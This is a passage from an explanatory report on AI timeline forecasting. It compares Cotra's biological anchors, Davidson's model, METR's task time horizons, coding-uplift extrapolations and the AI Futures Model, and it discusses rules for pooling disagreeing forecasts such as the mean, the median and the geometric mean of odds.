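1. Estimate how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. The answer is a probability distribution, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.
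2. Reduce the requirement over time to allow for better algorithms. Cotra assumed that it would halve every two to three years, up to a limit.
3. Project how much computation developers can afford. She assumed that its price would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output.
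4. For each year, find the probability that the requirement is no more than developers can afford.

If R is the requirement with 2020 algorithms, the probability for year *t* is

P(R ≤ dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms)

with all three quantities on the right taken for year *t*. Their product is effective compute.

The training requirement is the hardest part to estimate, because nobody has trained such a model. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and considered several ways, called "anchors", to measure the computation that produced it.

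| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with a brain's processing power, and feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The same processing power, with one adjustable number per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
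| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than any anchor suggests | No figure | 10% |

The horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network has helped. It is very short for a model that predicts the next word, but might be months for one that learns to run a company. Cotra estimated the total computation by multiplying the computation for each second of experience by the length of the horizon and by the number of examples a network of that size needs. She considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty, since it could be anything from one second to a billion seconds.

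The model gives a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. Epoch AI compared the model's results with Davidson's, using fitted curves to fill gaps in the published figures. The last row shows Cotra's 2022 revision.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, AGI | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Cotra 2020, transformative AI | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| Cotra 2022, transformative AI | 15% | 60% | No figure |

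The two original models nearly agree about 2030 but differ fourfold by 2050. Cotra's model assumes that some amount of computation is enough and that developers get closer to it every year. Davidson's model has no such threshold, so each failed trial makes success on the next a little less likely.

Cotra's model does not show that a system with enough computation would plan or understand power. A human brain can do both, but a network that performs as many operations may not. The longer training horizons give some reason to expect planning, because they involve tasks whose results come late. None of the anchors covers strategic awareness. To get a figure for APS systems, a forecaster would have to estimate how likely a transformative model is to have both properties, then add the chance that an APS system becomes feasible before any transformative model does.

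### The 2022 revision

The revision that raised Cotra's probability for 2036 to 35% also moved her median ten years earlier, to about 2040. Besides lowering her threshold, she no longer thought that the first transformative systems would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made short horizons more plausible. She added an anchor for simply scaling up language models to about the size of a brain. She also found that she had underestimated how much computing a dollar could buy in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

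Cotra's new figures imply an annual hazard of about 6% between 2036 and 2040, but only 2% in the 2040s. Some readers thought this drop was too steep. She replied that growth in spending would slow in the 2040s or 2050s, though she expected her figures to change if she thought about them longer.

### Whether brains are a useful guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, he did not trust the anchors, and he expected a change in how people build AI that a steady rate of algorithmic improvement could not represent. If existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, he thought researchers would probably find a better one sooner, because they would be looking hard for it.

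*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* responds that most of this criticism concerns assumptions that Cotra's report explicitly does not make. On this view, training a huge AI system with 2020 methods is a brute-force route to advanced AI, and a better method would only bring the date forward, so Cotra's model gives something like a latest plausible date. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the critics' specific objections but still finds the model useful for setting bounds. This is a fair defence of the method, but it means that readers should not treat the 2052 median as a best guess.

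Basing a forecast on comparisons with the brain can also have odd effects. In 2022 researchers found that language models make better use of computation if they train on more data. Cotra had set the size of her model by comparison with the brain, and a model of that size now seemed to need more data, so she counted the finding as a reason to expect transformative AI later. One commenter thought it strange that discovering a more efficient way to train good models should push the predicted date back.

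Data might also be scarcer than computation. A reader who reviewed *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post in which Cotra released the model, argues that one can account for this in her framework by raising the 2020 requirement and replacing the trend in algorithms with one for data collection. The reader admits that the results would then be less interesting.

The choice of anchors mattered less than critics feared. Astral Codex Ten reports that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the one based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the dates.

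### How the inputs have fared

Cotra's projections for spending and the price of computation were close to what happened, but she greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Astral Codex Ten compares her inputs with measurements that Epoch AI made between 2020 and 2025. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency tripled each year. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while she had expected 3.6-fold. Algorithms account for most of the difference, and training runs also became longer, which her model had not allowed for.

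Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on the image-recognition result that Davidson also used, in which the computation needed halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but not at transformative AI. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest improvements. Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other major part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist had also warned about this input, though his main objection was that the model mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper.

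The estimated date depends strongly on how fast training compute grows. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor is 11 tenfold increases above that. Training compute would reach the anchor around 2040 if it grew 3.6-fold a year, or around 2031 if it grew 10.7-fold a year. Cotra's median was later than 2040 partly because she expected growth to slow after 2025.

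More detailed recalculations give a similar answer. In 2023 Davidson published a version of Cotra's model in which AI speeds up AI research, and its median was 2043. John Crox put Epoch AI's measurements into that version in 2025 and got 2030.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that one badly estimated input can ruin an otherwise good forecast. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten doubts that the explanation is so simple, because Cotra's 2022 revision listed about five reasons for an earlier date and faster algorithmic progress was not directly among them. Several inputs could each have moved the date, so getting 2030 by correcting one of them does not prove that the others were right. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised Cotra's model for using single values for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved. Using ranges would have widened the forecast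 and made early arrival look more likely. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median.

These checks cover how fast effective compute has grown, but not how much a transformative model needs. If the requirement is closer to the long-horizon anchor, even 10.7-fold growth would not reach it until about 2033, and only if the trend lasted that long. Yudkowsky's new method has not appeared. Developers have kept scaling up deep learning, as Cotra's model assumed, and have also begun giving models more computation when they answer questions.

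Davidson's conservative assumption about computation is also out of date. It implied that the largest training run in 2036 would use about 2,200 times as much computation as GPT-3 had. Epoch AI has measured growth in training computation, excluding gains from algorithms, at 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs would have reached the 2036 level by 2026.

This changes his forecast surprisingly little. If computation keeps growing at that rate until 2036, his computation-based version now gives AGI about a 10% chance by then. If growth slows so much that computation reaches only his aggressive assumption, the chance is about 6%. The original figures were 7% and 13%. Faster growth adds future trials, but the model also counts all the computation since 2020 as failed trials. Davidson had calculated that his overall estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6% if AGI had not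 arrived by 2025. It had not, so the model's forecast fell during the years in which AI improved fastest.

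## Extrapolating from measured capabilities

Forecasters can also extrapolate from measurements of what AI systems can do, which neither Davidson's model nor Cotra's uses. They choose a measured quantity that has been growing steadily, estimate its growth rate, and decide what value it will have when AI reaches the threshold. The remaining growth and the growth rate then give a date. Since forecasters are unsure of all these inputs, they have a computer pick a value for each from a stated range, calculate the date, and repeat this thousands of times. The share of dates that fall by the end of a given year is the cumulative probability for that year.

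### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it. AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

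METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve for the probability of success *p* on a task of length *t*:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount, β. The 50% horizon is the length at which the log-odds are zero, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which they equal log 4.

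*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the 50% horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or one doubling about every 4.7 months.

The 12-hour figure is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, more than a year of progress at the recent pace. The interval is wide because the test had become too easy. Of 19 software engineering tasks thought to take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because METR (2026) had measured how long people took on only five of the 31 tasks in its suite that were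 eight hours or longer.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and found some capabilities still growing exponentially.

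Cotra, who now works at METR, wonders whether the concept breaks down for very long tasks. Several people can't easily share a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on the one before, but they can share a month of software work and nearly always should share a year of it. Very long tasks may therefore be collections of shorter ones. In the extreme case, agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

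### The required horizon and the shape of the curve

To predict when the Automated Coder will arrive from time horizons, a forecaster needs to know what horizon such a system would have, and estimates of this vary enormously. In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his median estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Lifland's 2025 range for the similar superhuman-coder threshold ran from one month to 1,200 years.

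The table below converts these requirements into dates. It starts from an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, which METR published in May 2026, and counts 2,000 hours as a year's work. The third column uses Kokotajlo's April estimate that the horizon doubles every four months. The last column assumes that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Faster and faster doubling |
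|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 5.7 | April 2028 | November 2027 |
| One year | 9.3 | June 2029 | June 2028 |
| 1,200 years | 19.6 | November 2032 | April 2029 |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | September 2029 |

Lifland's range of requirements produces dates four and a half years apart if doubling is steady, but only 17 months apart if it accelerates. The second gap is smaller because even infinitely many accelerating doublings take no more than 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

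Forecasters call such growth superexponential. Lifland defends it in his AXRP interview by arguing that AI will eventually be better than any person at tasks of every length, which would make its horizon infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth must speed up at some point. He also thinks that a system needs to learn far fewer new skills to go from 100-year to 500-year tasks than from one-minute to five-minute tasks. Forecasters can't determine from either argument when the speedup begins or how strong it is. Lifland considers this uncertainty one of the method's two biggest limitations, along with the disagreement over what an automated coder requires.

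The original *AI 2027* model gave superexponential growth a 45% chance, steady exponential growth 45%, and slower growth 10%. In June 2025 the blogger titotal objected that the superexponential version predicted early arrival almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. The last column of the table has the same defect, because its forecast depends mostly on the assumed curve and barely on the latest measurement. If the horizon in May 2026 had been 11 seconds instead of 3.1 hours, and the first doubling had still taken four months, the horizon would still become infinite in September 2029.

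The AI Futures Project replaced that model at the end of 2025. Lifland says the team had put much less work into the old model than into the new one. The old model predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030 because he allowed for unknown errors, and he now thinks the later date looks more accurate. He still expects superexponential growth, giving it a 90% chance in the new model, with a wide range of possible strengths, some too weak to make much practical difference.

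Past data cannot show whether growth is exponential or faster. METR found that exponential growth fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the pace could have changed since. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses the results and reaches the conclusion in its title. It estimates that, if growth is exponential, the doubling time is about 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1.

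Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal proportional increases in time horizon represent equal progress. They reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length. Between two and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rose. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But METR (2026) had no tasks longer than 30 hours in this suite, so its results can't show how difficulty changes between 30 hours and the year-long tasks in Kokotajlo's requirement.

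Errors in the horizons affect forecasts less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that is only 1.2 doublings, which moves a forecast by about five months.

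### The uplift calculation

The AI Futures Project now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a version simple enough to work by hand. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1. If U₀ is the uplift today, U₁ the uplift at the threshold and *d* the doubling time in months, then

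months until arrival = d × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs in August 2026 were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19). At five months each, that is 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time.

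| Input changed | Doublings needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today of 1.04 | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| Uplift today of 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today of 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 4.2 | March 2030 |
| Uplift at the threshold of 10 | 3.2 | December 2027 |
| Uplift at the threshold of 40 | 5.3 | October 2028 |

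The threshold matters least, since doubling it adds only about five months to the wait. This is the method's main advantage over time horizons, for which Lifland's range of requirements spanned a factor of 14,400. The doubling time has the largest proportional effect, because doubling it doubles the wait.

The evidence is weakest for today's uplift. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Estimates from Anthropic staff surveyed in April had a geometric mean of 4. Subtracting 1 from 1.04 and 4 gives 0.04 and 3, which differ by a factor of 75. This difference moves the arrival date by 31 months.

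The estimates of current uplift and of its growth rate also depend on the same Anthropic surveys, so someone who distrusts the staff's estimate of 4 has reason to distrust the growth rate too. In those surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means that uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters adjusted the doubling time to 3.5 months because one of Anthropic's models was ahead of the company's usual trend, and Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. Combining an uplift of 1.04 with a longer doubling time would put arrival later than any date in the table.

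To turn uncertain inputs into yearly probabilities, suppose a forecaster gives Kokotajlo's value for each input a 50% chance and splits the rest equally between a lower and a higher value. The alternatives are 1.2 and 4 for the uplift today, 3.5 and 10 months for the doubling time, and 10 and 40 for the threshold. If the inputs are independent, the 27 combinations imply a 33% chance that the Automated Coder arrives by the end of 2027, 70% by the end of 2028, 84% by the end of 2029 and 91% by the end of 2030. The median is still May 2028. The 10th percentile is ten months before the median and the 90th is 21 months after it, because a slow doubling time adds the most delay when many doublings remain.

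### The full AI Futures Model

The full model tries to represent what makes uplift grow. Its main parts form a loop:

1. Effective compute rises as the leading developer uses more computation for training and finds better algorithms.
2. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. This share follows an S-shaped curve that by default would level off at 105%, so that AI can do all coding at some finite level of effective compute.
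3. AI also improves at research judgement, or "research taste", which includes choosing worthwhile experiments. Better judgement gets more progress out of the same computing power.
4. Coding labour, computing power and research judgement together determine how fast algorithms improve, which raises effective compute again.

In August, the forecasters began accounting for the time needed to train a new model before better algorithms take effect, which makes a very rapid acceleration less likely.

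The forecasters can set the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires using time horizon, uplift or revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and each forecaster guesses what revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose the inputs for all three. The team admits that its existing views may have influenced its choices, though it tried to make them before looking at the results.

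The forecasters then adjusted the model's results using their own judgement. These were their August forecasts for the Automated Coder, assuming progress as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% | Average hazard between the 50% and 90% dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 49% a year |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 7% a year |
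| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 4% a year |

The 10% dates are within five months of one another, while the 90% dates are 40 years apart. Part of the spread comes from the model's slower projected growth in computing power and research staff in later years, which lengthens the late tail.

The forecasters also trust the model to different degrees. Kokotajlo largely accepted its result and moved it a month earlier. With Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance by January 2030, which Halstead lowered to 60%, partly to allow for factors nobody had thought of. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of good training data. Much of the probability of a late arrival therefore comes from doubts the model doesn't represent. By November, Lifland and colleagues expected the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher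 in 2027, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### METR's simpler model

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 METR research note by Thomas Kwa, presents a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa thought the larger model was far too sensitive to time horizons. Changing one parameter, which sets how much the horizon's growth speeds up, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's model leaves out time horizons and does not treat research taste as a separate skill.

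It tracks the share *f* of AI research tasks that AI can do. People concentrate on the remaining tasks, so their labour goes 1/(1 − f) times as far: twice as far when AI does half the tasks, and 100 times as far when it does 99%. The share depends on effective compute, *E*:

f / (1 − f) = (E / E₀)^v

Here E₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly automation increases with effective compute. Going from 50% to 99% of tasks raises the left-hand side from 1 to 99, so effective compute must grow by a factor of 99^(1/v). Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so the factor is between about 1,000 and 240 million.

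He assumes that in early 2026 algorithms were improving fivefold a year and computing power was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. At that rate, going from 50% to 99% automation would take 2.7 to 7.5 years. The full simulation also includes slower growth in computing power after 2029 and faster research due to automation. Its median date for 99% automation is late 2032 in the note's summary, but mid-2032 later in the note.

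Kwa assumed that growth is never superexponential, that AI never automates quite all the work, and that doing more of the automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of people to do the rest. These assumptions all delay arrival, but he still suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. However, he would also count it as a wall if computing power and the workforce grew more slowly from about 2030 and companies found no new way to spend resources on better AI. The AI Futures Project already expects that slower growth, so his prediction depends heavily on companies finding a new way.

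Kwa calls his parameter values educated guesses and spent only about 15 hours on the model. He doubts that anyone can test it on earlier years, because AI automated so little research before 2025. The model shows that early dates do not depend on superexponential time horizons. But because Kwa based it on the AI Futures Model, the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

### Benchmarks and real work

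METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. The people METR times are new to each task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new employee than for someone who knows the project. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks and that their performance drops substantially when their work is judged as a whole.

Research involves much more judgement than these tests do. For its November update, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research.

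Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap. For the same models at 80% success, he calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own staff's work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work lagged by a constant factor of 33, they would be five doublings behind, a delay of about 20 months if each doubling takes four months. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than these extrapolations predict. If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

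Naam estimated the longer horizons in this comparison from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from METR measurements, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible, an objection he discusses. His ratios are too uncertain to use as a correction factor, but they are a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon of one year as proof that AI can do a year of an engineer's work. Uplift avoids some of this problem because it concerns real work, though much of the evidence for it is engineers' opinions about their own speed.

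### From coding and research to APS systems

Either the Automated Coder or an APS system could come first, so forecasts for the Automated Coder do not set an earliest or latest date for APS systems. Forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher are more informative about advanced capability, because AI that reached that milestone would probably outperform the best humans at AI research. The probability of reaching it by a given year is therefore a rough minimum for the probability of advanced capability by then.

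Time horizons also provide some evidence of planning, because METR's longer tasks include debugging in which each fix reveals a new problem. Uplift provides less, since even a tool that doesn't plan can save an engineer time. Neither measures strategic awareness. An AI could reach a horizon of many years, or an uplift of 20, without using a model of what power over people would let it do.

A forecaster who wants a figure for APS systems has to estimate these connections separately. Lifland's August forecast gives the Automated Coder a 90% chance of arriving by October 2070 if progress is as fast as is technically feasible. If APS systems are 95% likely to be feasible by then with the Automated Coder and 40% likely without it, their overall probability is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 90%. To compare this with Carlsmith's unconditional 65%, the forecaster also has to allow for slowdowns.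 If there is a 20% chance of a long slowdown that would cut the probability to 50%, the figure falls to about 82%.

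## Combining estimates that disagree

Estimates for APS systems differ widely, so getting a single figure requires a pooling rule, a formula that combines several probabilities into one. The twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report make a good test case because they all estimated the probability of arrival by 2070, and their answers ranged from 10% to over 99%.

The simplest rules take the mean or the median. Another, the geometric mean of odds, works with the odds of an event, which are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A probability of 75%, for example, is odds of 3 to 1. To pool *n* forecasts this way, one multiplies their odds, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back to a probability:

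pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. A trimmed version drops the highest and lowest forecasts first.

The results depend on how one reads the anonymous computer scientist's answer, which was "over 99%" or possibly "over 0.99%".

| Rule | Read as 99% | Read as 99.9% | Read as 0.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 63% | 63% | 54% |
| Median | 70% | 70% | 65% |
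| Geometric mean of odds | 68% | 72% | 50% |
| The same, trimmed | 66% | 66% | 56% |

If one of the twelve reviewers moves from 99% to 99.9%, the mean rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the probability given by the geometric mean of odds rises by four points. That reviewer's odds increase about tenfold, from 99:1 to 999:1. The twelfth root of ten is 1.21, so the pooled odds rise by 21%. Moving from 50% to 91% would have the same effect. An answer of 100% would make the pooled figure 100%, whatever the other eleven reviewers thought.

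Few people can tell a belief of 99% from one of 99.9%, which is a good reason to prefer the median or the trimmed figure for these twelve answers.

### When each rule is right

The right rule for combining forecasts depends on why they differ. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) show in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the mean is exactly right when each forecast applies to a different case and only one of the cases is real. Suppose a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true if it refers to the English city and an 80% chance if it refers to the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being true.

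When two experts give probabilities of 1% and 10% and it's unclear which to trust, *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean, 5.5%, over the geometric mean of odds, which gives 3.2%.

The argument for taking the geometric mean of the odds is that log-odds measure evidence. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of one forecast of 0.1% and another of 50%, which pool to about 3%. Their arithmetic mean is about 25%, and it would still be about 25% if the first forecaster had said one in a million. If that forecaster knows something the other doesn't, the arithmetic mean loses most of that information, but 3% is much too low if the forecaster is merely overconfident.

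The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether one pools forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance of APS systems by 2070 and another gives 80%. Both the geometric mean of odds and the arithmetic mean pool these to 50%. The forecasters then learn something that both consider twice as likely if APS systems will be feasible by 2070 as if they won't, so their forecasts rise to 33% and 89%. The geometric mean of odds is now 67%, which is also what a 50% forecast would become after the same evidence. The arithmetic mean is 61%, so under that rule the order changes the result.

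The median is attractive because outliers don't affect it. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* points out that this is a weakness when the outliers are closest to the truth.

Carlsmith's reviewers don't fit neatly into any of these cases. They gave overall judgements based on much the same evidence, which favours the geometric mean. But some of them also read the definition differently, which favours the arithmetic mean, because Carlsmith can have intended only one reading.

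### Scores on questions that have resolved

On about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds did slightly better than the median or the mean. Its average Brier score was 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean (lower is better). Giving recent forecasts more weight made a larger difference, improving the geometric mean's score to 0.116 and the mean's to 0.122. The recency-weighted mean therefore scored better than the unweighted geometric mean.

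Other evidence is less direct. *Predicting replicability* compared ways of pooling forecasts of whether published studies would replicate. The average error was 0.422 for the mean, 0.412 for the median, and 0.39 for the share of forecasters above 50%, which did best. But this measure of error rewards exaggeration, because someone who believes the probability is 60% can expect a smaller error by saying 100%. So it favours any pooling rule that produces more extreme figures.

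In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, the mean of the experts' forecasts ranked in the top half 36 times out of 44. Because the comparison was with individual experts, the result is a reason to pool estimates but doesn't show which pooling rule to use.

### Extremising

Extremising means pushing a pooled probability away from 50%, usually by multiplying its log-odds by a factor greater than 1. With a factor of 1.5, the reviewers' 68% becomes 76%.

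The reason to do this is that forecasters may each hold evidence that the others lack. Suppose two people start at 50%, see independent evidence, and each arrive at 80%. Someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds (4 × 4 = 16) and conclude 94%. The mean, median and geometric mean all give 80%. But if both people had seen the same evidence, 80% would be right, and multiplying the odds would count that evidence twice.

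Tammet and colleagues cite two 2014 studies in which extremising improved scores in forecasting tournaments. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) uses a mathematical model to show that extremising slightly is more likely to help than to harm when forecasters differ in how much they know, though it can still make a forecast worse. On the Metaculus questions, an extremising factor of about 1.5 improved the scores, but that was the best factor in hindsight. A factor of 2.5 made one of the two standard scores worse.

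Pushing an estimate away from 50% can also move it in the wrong direction. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If forecasters give an average of 30% for tomorrow, their evidence suggests rain is more likely than usual, so the figure should go up, away from 20%, rather than down, away from 50%.

AI's arrival has no such base rate, and the choice of starting point can greatly change the result. Suppose a group gives AGI a 30% chance by 2030. Extremising by a factor of 1.5 from a starting point of 50% lowers this to 22%. Starting from the 6% that Davidson's model implies for 2030 raises the group's 30% to 53%.

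Carlsmith's reviewers and the Good Judgment superforecasters all read the same long report, and the superforecasters then worked as a team. Both groups shared so much information that extremising their figures would be hard to justify.

### Samotsvety's forecasts

For each result in 2022, Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest of its eleven members' forecasts and took the geometric mean of odds of the other nine. In January 2023 eight members forecast again, and Samotsvety published both the geometric mean of odds and the ordinary mean, but did not say whether it had dropped any forecasts.

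| Forecast | Pooled probability | Individual answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: AGI within 20 years | 32% | 10–70% |
| 2022: AGI by 2100 | 73% | 45–80% |
| 2023: AGI by 2030 | 30% | 20–40% |
| 2023: AGI by 2050 | 63% | 44–75% |
| 2023: AGI by 2100 | 82% | 67–93% |

The two rules gave results within about a percentage point of each other in 2023 because no answer was close to 0% or 100%. Trimming matters more for a question like one from 2022 about whether transformative AI would arrive by 2100, where answers ranged from 45% to 99.5%. The pooled estimate was 81%, assuming no catastrophe came first.

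Samotsvety's forecasts seem to have moved sharply in a few months, from a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042 to a 30% chance by 2030. The group attributed the change to further thought and to time spent with the latest AI systems. But it had also changed its threshold for AGI. In 2022 the threshold was a transformation as profound as the one cheap AI would bring by replacing human labour, and in 2023 it was passing an adversarial Turing test, which is probably easier.

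Samotsvety also checked whether its members' social circle was affecting the result. Many came from effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. The five who had not been heavily involved in it before joining put the probability of AGI within 20 years at 26%, lower than the whole group did, but the probability by 2100 at 77%, which was higher. This is mild evidence against a simple bias towards early dates. The forecasts still aren't independent, since most members had read Carlsmith's report and the group had discussed it section by section.

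### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

When forecasters give whole probability curves, one can average their probabilities for each year or average the years they give for each probability. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) calls the first method vertical averaging and the second horizontal averaging.

Suppose Ana is sure that APS systems will become feasible between the start of 2027 and the start of 2037, and considers every date in that range equally likely. Ben is just as sure that this will happen between the start of 2060 and the start of 2080.

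| | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2028 | 2032 | 2036 | 100% |
| Ben | 2062 | 2070 | 2078 | 0% |
| Averaging their years | 2045 | 2051 | 2057 | 0% |
| Averaging their probabilities | 2029 | Any from 2037 to 2060 | 2076 | 50% |

Averaging the years produces a confident forecast of arrival in the 2040s and 2050s, decades in which Ana and Ben both think arrival is almost or entirely impossible. Averaging the probabilities keeps both Ana's dates and Ben's as possibilities. The two methods always give the same mean date, here 2051, but *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) notes that averaging the years never gives a wider spread than averaging the probabilities.

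A narrower forecast is sometimes better. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), averaged probabilities tend to be underconfident, and one study found that averaging quantiles (here, the years) worked better when the individual forecasts had large biases. Averaging the years makes sense if Ana and Ben are estimating the same thing with errors in opposite directions. If they disagree about whether current methods are enough for APS systems, one of them is probably about right, and there is little reason to choose a date halfway between theirs.

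Averaging years also leaves out anyone who thinks AI may never arrive. Samotsvety's average year for a 90% chance of AGI was 2164, but this covers only six of the eight forecasters, because the other two gave no year. Epoch AI fitted a curve to each forecaster's answers, pooled the probabilities, and got 90% by 2104. Some of the difference comes from the fitted curves, which gave 89% by 2100, whereas the forecasters' own answers pooled to 82%.

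### From people to methods

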